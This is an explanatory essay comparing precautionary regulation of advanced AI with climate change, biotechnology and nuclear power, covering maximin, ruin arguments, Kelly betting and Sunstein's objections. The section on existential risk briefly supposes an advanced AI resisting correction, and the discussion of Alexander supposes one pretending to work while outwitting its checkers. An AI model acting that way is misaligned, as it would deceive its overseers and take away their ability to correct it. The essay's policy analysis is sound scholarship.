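# Precautionary regulation of advanced AI compared with climate change, biotechnology and nuclear energy

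## What does it mean to regulate with precaution?

Precautionary regulation means restricting an activity because it might do serious harm, before scientists have established that it does. The idea is usually called the precautionary principle, a name that covers a family of principles sharing the claim that possible serious harm can justify protective action. Governments first adopted the idea in environmental and health policy, and people now appeal to it in arguments over artificial intelligence.

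A regulator needs a precautionary principle when experts warn of a disaster that they cannot quantify. Suppose a company wants to sell a new chemical. Some specialists can describe how it might poison a water supply but cannot estimate how likely that is, and others think the worry is far-fetched. The poisoning may happen while the regulator waits for better evidence, but restricting the chemical at once may deprive people of something useful for years because of a danger that never existed. Postponing the decision does not avoid it, since the chemical is either on sale or not in the meantime.

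### The Rio and Wingspread formulations

Most discussions of precaution start from two texts of the 1990s. The weaker is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as their reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". They may still reject a measure because it would cost more than it could save. The principle also applies to states "according to their capabilities", so a poor country may do less than a rich one.

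The stronger text came from a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The convener's account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), lists treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists among the 32 participants. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that when damage follows, the victims have to prove what caused it. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even where nobody has fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the activity's proponent, rather than the public, to carry the burden of proof, and an open, democratic process that includes the people at risk and considers every alternative,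 including doing nothing.

Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread Statement covers any threat of harm and omits the word "cost-effective". A government can comply with Principle 15 and still do nothing, as long as it has a reason other than scientific uncertainty, whereas the Wingspread Statement says that measures "should be taken".

The Wingspread demand requires a product's proponent to show that it is safe up to some threshold, where otherwise opponents would have to show that it is harmful up to some threshold. The hard question is where to set the threshold. Some critics have read the demand as a ban on everything new, because nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe, but this is a misconception according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Who bears the burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence.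 A company that must demonstrate safety has a reason to run tests. As the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri pointed out in 2007, a company that may sell its product until somebody demonstrates harm can have a reason not to run them.

### Harm, evidence and response

Neither text works as a rule until someone decides how bad a harm must be, how much evidence makes it a threat, and what to do about it. The economist Alan Randall wrote the general form as a sentence with three blanks: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, use a remedy more potent than R. Depending on how the blanks are filled, the rule could justify a ban over a rumour about a rash, or only a warning label for near-certain mass poisoning. Two people who both believe in precaution can therefore disagree about almost every actual case.

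Precautionary regulation treats evidence differently from ordinary science. Researchers guard mainly against false positives, or reporting links that do not exist, because these errors distort the knowledge that later work builds on. In return, they accept that they will miss some real links for a while. A regulator who applies the same standard to a suspected poison may leave it on the market until the harm is proven, and several philosophers conclude that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed hazards. Toxicologists already follow this approach when they set a limit for people by taking a dose that laboratory animals tolerate and dividing it, usually by 100. The 100 is a safety margin that regulators keep until they know more, rather than a finding about any particular chemical.

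The response can also be something short of a ban. Randall's remedies range from averting the threat altogether to repairing the damage and adapting to what remains. He is more willing to act on weak evidence when the remedy will itself produce more evidence, as a closely monitored trial might. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two constraints that the philosopher Daniel Steel adds. A version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also count against it, and the regulator should choose the cheapest measure that passes this test. Suppose faint evidence of harm is enough to ban a pesticide, but there is equally faint evidence that the ban would cause a famine. That version of the principle then also counts against the ban, and Steel would have the regulator require stronger evidence until the contradiction goes away.

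### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much evidence a regulator can reasonably ask for depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed, by calculation or from past experience. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which houses will burn but has a good idea how many. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which people don't know the distribution, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

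Decision theorists have since refined these terms and added another. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has only partial and imprecise probabilities for them, or none. Under ignorance, the decision-maker does not know all the possible outcomes.

Ignorance of hazards has led to serious harm. The European Environment Agency's study of late lessons from early warnings gives the examples of asbestos, whose dust causes the cancer mesothelioma, and chlorofluorocarbons, synthetic chemicals that opened a hole in the ozone layer. Both were useful, and people learned of the hazards too late to prevent irreversible effects. The delay between exposure and illness was so long that decades of further harm were already unavoidable before anyone could have acted. Regulators cannot assess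 a hazard that nobody has thought of, so they can only address it indirectly. The first two of the agency's twelve lessons were that governments should acknowledge ignorance and respond to it, and that they should fund long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

Real cases move between these categories. Asbestos moved from ignorance to uncertainty once people suspected a link with lung disease, and for a time people disregarded the suspicion because it was unproven. Experts also often have a rough sense that one outcome is more likely than another but cannot defend a specific probability. Steel thinks this middle condition is closer to what people mean by scientific uncertainty than a complete absence of probabilities.

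### Expected value and maximin

The standard rule for decisions under risk is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Cost-benefit analysis applies this rule with value measured in money. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

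The table sets out the choice over the new chemical, with invented values.

| | The chemical is safe | The chemical is disastrous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | −900 | −900 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who follows maximin restricts the chemical whatever the odds of disaster, because the worst outcome of restricting (0) is better than the worst outcome of approving (−900). A regulator who follows expected value also considers the probability of disaster, *p*. Restricting is worth 0, and approving is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*, so the two options are equal in value when *p* is one in ten. If *p* is one in a hundred, approving has an expected value of 90, and the expected-value regulator approves. If *p* is one in five, the expected value of approving is −100, and both regulators restrict. They therefore disagree whenever *p* is above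 zero and below one in ten.

Expected-value reasoning can also justify great caution when the stakes are high. If the disaster is ten times worse, at −9,000, the break-even probability falls to about one in ninety.

Under uncertainty, the regulator has no value for *p*. The economist John Harsanyi proposed treating the possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Approval in the table then averages −400, so a regulator following him would restrict the chemical. But if the experts had listed twenty distinct ways in which the chemical might be safe and one in which it would be disastrous, the same method would favour approval, although nobody would have learned anything about the chemical.

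Expected value makes most sense when choices repeat. An insurer who takes thousands of favourable bets will make money overall, even though many of the bets lose. Knight doubted that an intelligent person ever regards a single decision as wholly isolated, unless it stakes the person's entire fortune or life.

The cautious option is not always obvious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might do no good. In every case the treatment harms land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17 (a dead lake and sick animals), and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12. Maximin therefore favours leaving it alone.

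A different rule, minimax regret, favours treatment. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and the best that any choice could have yielded in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from leaving it alone. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer the regret rule, which gives some weight to benefits forgone.

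### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every decision. John Rawls, the political philosopher most closely associated with it, wrote that it "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* quotes this remark and one of Rawls's examples, which compares two lotteries. One pays either nothing or 1,000, and the other pays either a thousandth or 1. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is better, but that choice is absurd unless the player needs the extra thousandth to stay alive.

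Rawls wanted the rule for one unusual choice, in a thought experiment where people settle the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. They choose once, and they cannot renegotiate if they end up without basic liberties. Rawls named the features that make maximin rational there, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned them into a test for precaution. Gardiner (2004) gave a three-part version in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*. The fuller statement, from 2006, has four conditions:

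1. The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday example. The premium is a small loss, but losing an uninsured home would be unbearable for most households.

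The second condition takes the most judgment. In the table, it holds if the regulator finds 0 fully acceptable and regards the extra 100 as a luxury. If the 100 stands for a cure for a common disease, the condition probably fails. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some values cannot be traded against each other. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain could justify risking them.

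The fourth condition, that the threat be credible, excludes fanciful dangers. A threat is credible if it has enough scientific support to count in a precautionary decision, even without an assigned probability. David Resnik, a philosopher who defends a similar requirement, would consider whether the hypothesis is coherent, explains anything and has precedents or close analogies. He also distinguishes plausibility from likelihood, so a threat can meet this condition even if the people assessing it think it very unlikely to occur.

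Rawls later said that the absence of probabilities played a minor role and that the second and third conditions mattered most. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* helps make sense of this by distinguishing two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is pessimism when probabilities are missing. The other is a greater concern for bad outcomes as such, which a person can have even when they know the exact odds.

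Some philosophers doubt that any such list of conditions is adequate. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures the practice, and points to the variety of precautions that navigators use. Gardiner finds the list useful in practice because many people who believe they are attacking the precautionary principle are really arguing that its conditions are not met in a particular situation. Gardiner thinks a reasonable case can be made that climate change does meet them.

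### Existential catastrophe and advanced AI

The most extreme candidate for an unacceptable outcome is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Such a loss could happen even if people survived, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. A plague that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

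Advanced AI means today's most capable general AI systems and the more capable ones developers are trying to build, up to superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Some researchers think it could lead to existential catastrophe because developers can't reliably make such systems pursue the goals people intend. A system with other goals and more ability than its overseers might resist correction, and people might then permanently lose control of their future. Some of these researchers therefore want governments to regulate advanced AI before anyone has proved the danger. Their critics answer that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops argued in the same way, and that the world suffered greatly because it listened to them.

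## Would an argument from existential stakes forbid every new technology?

The critics' reply has force because the simplest argument for restricting AI could apply to almost any invention. The argument is that a technology might destroy humanity, that no benefit could make up for this, and that nobody should therefore develop the technology until its makers have shown it to be safe. If "might" only means that somebody can imagine the disaster, the argument would have forbidden vaccination, since the first doctor to try it could not strictly rule out creating a germ that killed everyone. Forbidding vaccination would have been a mistake, so people who invoke existential stakes against AI need some way to distinguish AI from vaccination.

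### Ruin and repeated exposure

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues, 2014) would require near-certainty of safety only from people whose projects might ruin the whole system that people depend on. For everything else, it recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Ruin here means a loss from which the whole system at risk cannot recover. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing, but one who loses all of it cannot. Most accidents are local, meaning that the harm doesn't spread. A pedestrian's death in traffic doesn't cause other pedestrians to die, and it may make some of them more careful. Systemic harm does spread. Taleb and his co-authors give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, which came after banks had grown dependent on one another during years of calm markets. They think analysts can often tell whether harm could spread by studying how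 a system is connected, even if nobody can estimate the probability.

Connected systems tend to produce fat tails, which are probability distributions in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, whereas body weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. When harm has fat tails, a long record of small losses is poor evidence about the next large one. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that distrust of scientific models is a reason for more caution, because unreliable models make extreme outcomes harder to rule out.

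Their main argument is about repeated exposure to a danger. Suppose that each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the chance of ruin when *p* is one in ten thousand.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
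|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Someone who finds it reasonable to gamble once at the risk of total ruin has the same reason to accept the second gamble and the ten-thousandth. Because the chance of ruin approaches certainty as the gambles continue, Taleb and colleagues want policymakers to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though ruin were inevitable.

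### When ruin is not inevitable

That conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. Suppose the first exposure carries a risk of one in ten thousand and each later exposure carries half the risk of the one before. The risks then add up to less than two in ten thousand, however long the series continues. If the exposures are independent, eventual ruin is certain only if the sum of the separate risks grows without limit. Even then, ruin may take an extremely long time. If the risk on the *k*th exposure is one in ten thousand divided by *k*, the sum grows without limit, but the chance of ruin after a million exposures is only about 0.14%.

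Risks fall this fast only if people can learn how to reduce them. Air travel became safer because people investigated crashes, which would not be possible after the ruin of civilisation. The risk of ruin therefore falls only if people learn about the danger from smaller failures first, or understand the mechanism well enough to prevent it.

The formula also assumes that the risk from each exposure is independent of the others, which is sometimes wrong. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) discusses an example that the judge Richard Posner had written about. Some scientists suggested that a collision in a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the Earth into a tiny, dense sphere. Suppose physicists put the chance that nature works this way at one in ten thousand, and that if it does, the accelerator's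 first run would destroy the planet. A thousand runs would then carry the same one-in-ten-thousand risk as a single run.

Taleb and his co-authors have a second argument that does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so a total loss that lasts forever counts as infinite. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

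This reasoning fails when caution also carries some chance of ruin. Imagine that developing a technology has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and that banning it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so because people would lack a defence against some future plague. Both options have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them, although the ban is plainly safer. A government could instead choose whichever option has the lower chance of ruin. It would then choose the ban, but it would also have to give up every benefit of modern medicine if that reduced the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Taleb and his co-authors avoid some of these problems by treating certain risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations. But if negligible risks can be set aside, the argument does depend on how probable ruin is.

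Phillips-Robins rejects the infinite cost for a simpler reason. People accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value, so they do not treat even their own lives as infinitely valuable. A very large finite cost still supports a good deal of caution. Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that minimum, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction has an expected cost of $60 billion, so a project that carried this risk would need to be worth more than $60 billion.

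The ruin argument doesn't forbid every technology, since most cannot cause harm that spreads through a whole system. This distinction works well for clear cases such as car crashes but is less helpful for intermediate ones. For example, Taleb and his co-authors exempt antibiotics as long as their use remains local, but doctors prescribe them worldwide. Taleb and his co-authors also point out that modern transport spreads disease rapidly between continents, yet few people would require airlines to prove near-certain safety against a pandemic before flying.

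### Alexander's Kelly bets

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of gambling in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023). He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared people alarmed about AI with the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s and, in Aaronson's view, left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power but explained why he still worried about AI.

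He imagined a gambler with $1,000 who can bet once a day on a coin flip, double or nothing, and who guesses correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar he bets returns $1.50 on average. If he bets everything every day, he will have about $7,600 on average after five flips. That average is misleading because there is a 76% chance that he has lost everything by then. It comes entirely from the 24% chance that he wins all five flips and has $32,000.

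The Kelly criterion, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of his money, a win multiplies his money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many flips, his growth rate approaches 0.75 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 × ln(1 − *f*), where ln is the natural logarithm. This rate is highest when *f* is one half, and his money then typically grows by about 14% a flip. If he stakes 90% each time, his average wealth grows faster, by 45% a flip, but his typical wealth shrinks by about 9% a flip, even though the bet is heavily in his favour.

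A gambler who considers only the next flip can miss the risk of ruin over many flips. In *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a player called Bob always accepts another round because it always raises his expected winnings. If nothing stops the game, he is certain to lose everything.

Alexander thinks science and technology are an excellent bet, but that people should never stake everything on them. Leaded petrol and thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused birth defects, were bad losses, but society mostly recovered. He then imagines ten gambles like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. About half fail and people die in accidents, but the successes still make the world rich and safe. With ten gambles like AI at the same odds, one failure is enough to kill everyone, and the chance that all ten succeed is 1 in 1,024.

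The contrast depends on the premise that AI puts everything at stake, which Alexander argues for only briefly. Earlier he says that a faulty aeroplane or reactor fails in limited and predictable ways, while a faulty AI might pretend to work, wait, and be cleverer than the people checking it. He concedes that opponents of every technology may have some story about why theirs is special, and offers Kelly betting as closer to his real objection. But the mathematics of betting shows only what would follow if AI were an all-or-nothing gamble, so his case still depends on the claim that AI is special, which he had just set aside.

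The even odds are also an assumption, and they account for most of the result. If civilisation gambled everything ten times, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster each time, it would still have a 99.9% chance of survival. Alexander says that every technology has some risk of destroying the world, and he gives vaccination as an example. If pursuing any technology that could destroy the world amounts to staking everything, then the first vaccination did too. The Kelly formula can't distinguish vaccination from AI, because it rules out staking everything however small the chance of losing, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Only the probability of disaster could justify accepting vaccination while doubting AI.

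A gambler can also vary his stake. Developers have released many AI systems, and each release gives them some chance to see what went wrong before they build the next. AI is closer to a series of partial bets if early failures are visible and limited, but Alexander's description is better if dangerous systems look safe until it is too late.

Aaronson has since moved towards Alexander's position. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts human extinction from superintelligence. In a post on the book, Aaronson remained less confident of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he wanted governments to take a more cautious approach.

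### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that there is usually no safe choice, whereas both arguments treat caution as safe. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considered a strong version of precaution, under which any possible danger to people or the environment calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objected that regulation also creates possible risks, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

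His examples included a US proposal to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred. The cost itself might also cause deaths, because people who become poorer tend to become less healthy. One disputed estimate is one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which would mean almost thirty deaths a year from the new limit. A higher estimate of $50 million per death would mean four. Officials also worried that higher water bills would push households towards private wells containing even more arsenic. A regulator who must prevent every possible harm could neither adopt the stricter limit nor keep the old one.

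Caution can also do harm by withholding something useful or encouraging a dangerous substitute. Long trials can keep an effective drug from patients, and a country without nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein suspects that the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one hazard at a time. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he wrote that the principle should be rejected because it leads "in no directions at all".

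Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, but objects to rules like the one adopted at Wingspread. Taleb and colleagues replied that he had failed to distinguish local harm from global ruin, which is a good answer in many cases. The deaths on both sides of the arsenic decision are local, so a regulator can count them and choose the option with fewer. If one option risks ruin and the other risks only a recoverable loss, a rule against ruin still clearly forbids the first.

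The objection arises again when both options might lead to catastrophe. Phillips-Robins points to research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or start it, and to missile defence, which might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. He also includes AI, which might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. That example is less symmetrical, because humanity can survive and recover without those cures. Restricting AI would carry a comparable danger only if it left humanity exposed to another existential catastrophe that AI could have prevented. Taleb and his co-authors accept that precautions can introduce systemic risks, so they prefer stopping a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention meant to control it.

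### Objections to maximin

More than twenty years later, Sunstein was more willing to accept strong precautions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he asks whether regulators should follow the maximin rule under uncertainty. He names AI among the problems that may involve such uncertainty, and he considers four objections.

One objection is that maximin is trivial. Gardiner's conditions allow the rule when people care little about the gains they would give up, but hardly anyone would reject it in those cases. If a dollar would remove an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, people should obviously pay it. Sunstein gives this objection considerable weight, since real precautions rarely require so little sacrifice. He thinks eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The hard question is whether to follow maximin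 when it means giving up a great deal.

Economists have also objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Someone who followed it would refuse a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible one. Sunstein rejects this objection because the example supplies probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases without them. He concedes that the objection has some force if regulators know the probability of the worst outcome lies within a narrow, low range.

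Sunstein also rejects the claim that uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal their beliefs. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this does not show that the dogs know the odds. He sees no good basis for deciding whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

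Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman. Officials can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice, and any choice amounts to a bet on some probabilities. He thinks they should estimate those probabilities as well as they can and use cost-benefit analysis, supported by an argument in words. This is good advice for making decisions, but it doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. In the example of the new chemical, a regulator who restricts it acts as if the chance of disaster were above one in ten. She may have no evidence for that figure, and she would be wise to treat it differently from one based on a thousand past cases.

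Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that the chance of catastrophe is, for example, between 1% and 5%. He largely accepts this but thinks that cases of complete uncertainty do arise, and that some exist now.

His own proposal, which does not require probabilities, is that regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a government that can easily afford to lose $10 million should probably allow it. If the worst case is extinction and the gain is modest, the answers to the same two questions favour a ban.

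Following maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that it knows are likely, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely hazards. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting for more information would be imprudent. But he notes that earlier writers offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for maximin, and he thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

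### How much evidence a grave threat needs

A regulator still has to decide which possible catastrophes to take seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) proposes that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the essay after *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

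Price compares the situation with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. Management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's own engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

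For AI, Price suggests that commercial aviation might provide a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. There are about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. Even this limit may be too lenient for a technology that threatens the whole species, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths.

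Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger from AI need much stronger evidence than people who want others to take it seriously. Similarly, an emergency department admits many people with harmless chest pain because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be much worse. Since leading AI researchers are among those giving the warnings, he thinks that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with enough confidence.

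Price's rule is sound as a rule about when to investigate a danger, but it doesn't determine whether to ban the technology, monitor it or pay for more research. It also applies to catastrophes that regulation might cause, so it cannot by itself settle a case with grave dangers on both sides.

The bar also can't be zero. If it were, anyone could stop any project by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Phillips-Robins answers that extravagant claims deserve lower probabilities to begin with. An official can believe that a policy would save ten lives, but a claim that it would save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. This is a reason to check such claims carefully, but a poor reason to dismiss one that many specialists support after examining the mechanism. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible serves the same purpose. Phillips-Robins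 doubts that a regulator can apply it without estimating probabilities, and he is right that judging credibility usually involves at least a rough estimate. But a regulator can have good reason to think a danger is not negligible without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 20%.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises another problem for anyone who sets a threshold. Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, since otherwise they would have to give up everything for a tiny gain in safety. To allow such trade-offs, it seems they must ignore either small differences in catastrophic risk or risks below some level. But many differences that are each small enough to ignore can add up to a large one.

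### Thoma's scope problem

Price's aviation benchmark has the same difficulty. It is a rate per flight, and nobody has settled what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. It might be one model, one year of development, or the whole effort to build superintelligence. At a risk of one in ten million per model, a thousand models would carry a combined risk of about one in ten thousand.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Time for caution* (2022) that risks serious and likely enough to call for precaution usually build up over time through many small decisions. Before applying the precautionary principle, a decision-maker has to choose whether to judge each decision separately or the whole series together.

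Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* applies this to AI, arguing that each slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of extinction, while the series may add a great deal. Suppose a government will not tolerate a risk of extinction above one in a thousand, and each new model adds one in ten thousand. A regulator who looks at one model at a time will approve every one, especially since each brings real benefits. After a hundred models, the total chance of extinction is about 1%, ten times the limit, so a regulator who considered all hundred together would have stopped them.

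A fixed limit on the total would not solve this, because real thresholds are vague and no single additional model ever seems to cross them. Thoma adds that people often disregard risks they have already survived, so they start counting again with each decision. This is partly reasonable, since a danger that has passed can no longer hurt anyone, but it is a mistake to ignore the decisions still to come. A regulator can avoid that mistake by evaluating a standing policy, such as approving every model below a certain risk, across all the models it will cover.

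Some harms also build up without any single disaster. Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, which lead to an abrupt catastrophe, and accumulative risks, which gradually weaken the systems people depend on until a shock makes them collapse. Before the 2008 crisis, banks reduced their cash reserves for years. While reserves were still adequate, a bank in trouble could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules. Central banks now use stress tests to look for such weaknesses early. If AI weakens political, economic and military institutions in a similar way, regulators who wait for a warning accident may not get one.

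Whether precaution would forbid everything also depends on which decisions a regulator assesses together. It makes more sense to group decisions that share a mechanism of harm, such as those about successive AI models that might all escape human control for the same reason. A regulator who adds together the risks of every future invention will arrive at an alarming total, and one who assesses each experiment separately will almost never find a reason to act. The regulator also has to add up the benefits across the same group, because a hundred useful models are worth more than one. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take a long enough view, given how they have handled climate change.

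### Five tests for a technology

Together, these authors supply five tests for deciding how much precaution a technology warrants.

1. Is there a credible route to ruin? Taleb and colleagues supply the distinction between ruin and recoverable harm, and Gardiner supplies the requirement that the threat be credible.
2. How well do people know the probability? This comes from Sunstein, who separates cases with known odds from those with only a range and those with no odds at all.
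3. Can people correct their errors in time? This comes from Alexander, whose gambler can recover from a lost bet only if he has kept something back.
4. What benefits does caution give up? Sunstein supplies this test too, when he asks how much a regulator loses by avoiding the worst case.
5. What dangers does caution create? This comes from Sunstein's earlier objection that regulation has risks of its own.

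Under Price's rule, the first test requires less evidence as the possible harm grows. Thoma's problem means that a regulator must decide whether to test a single product or the whole series, and must use the same scope for costs and benefits.

Vaccination shows how the tests work together. Nobody had a credible account of how it could end humanity, and doctors could begin with a few patients and stop if they fell ill. Refusing to try it would have left people exposed to smallpox, which was already killing many of them. A regulator could therefore have approved the first trial without knowing the exact probability of disaster.

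## How far does the argument apply to climate change?

Climate change is a harder case than vaccination. Scientists agree that warming is already doing serious damage and will do more, but they disagree about whether it could destroy civilisation.

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat near the Earth's surface. Physicists have understood this basic mechanism since the nineteenth century, and researchers can now estimate many of its consequences. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites projections for the four regions that grow most of the world's maize. If the world warms by 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, the chance of losing more than a tenth of their production in a given year is 7%. At 4°C it is 86%. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.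 If emissions and population growth are fairly high, around 2 billion people would live in such heat by 2070.

A government can put estimates like these into an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they support cutting emissions even if the chance of human extinction is zero. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, but finds it attractive when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, since conventional analysis may then recommend the same measures. The precautionary argument matters more when the feared outcome is the collapse of civilisation, which nobody has observed.

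### Could warming end civilisation?

Kemp and his co-authors complained that few researchers had studied whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction. They took the possibility seriously because changes in climate had helped bring down earlier societies and had played a part in all five great mass extinctions. They added that warming could start wars, spread disease, and cause shortages of food, water and land in many countries at once. A world under that strain might be unable to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

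These mechanisms have precedents, so they are credible threats in Gardiner's sense. But they make a stronger case that warming could cause a global catastrophe than that it could cause an existential one. Kemp and his co-authors define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. The survivors could still rebuild after such a loss. The most plausible route from warming to ruin is indirect, with a second disaster striking a world that warming has already weakened.

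The danger also depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a chance of at least 90% that the figure lies between 2°C and 5°C. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, and they worry about feedbacks that climate models often leave out. In some simulations, banks of low cloud that cool the planet break up at carbon dioxide levels that the world could approach by 2100, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues admit that such effects are largely speculative, but see this as a reason to study them sooner.

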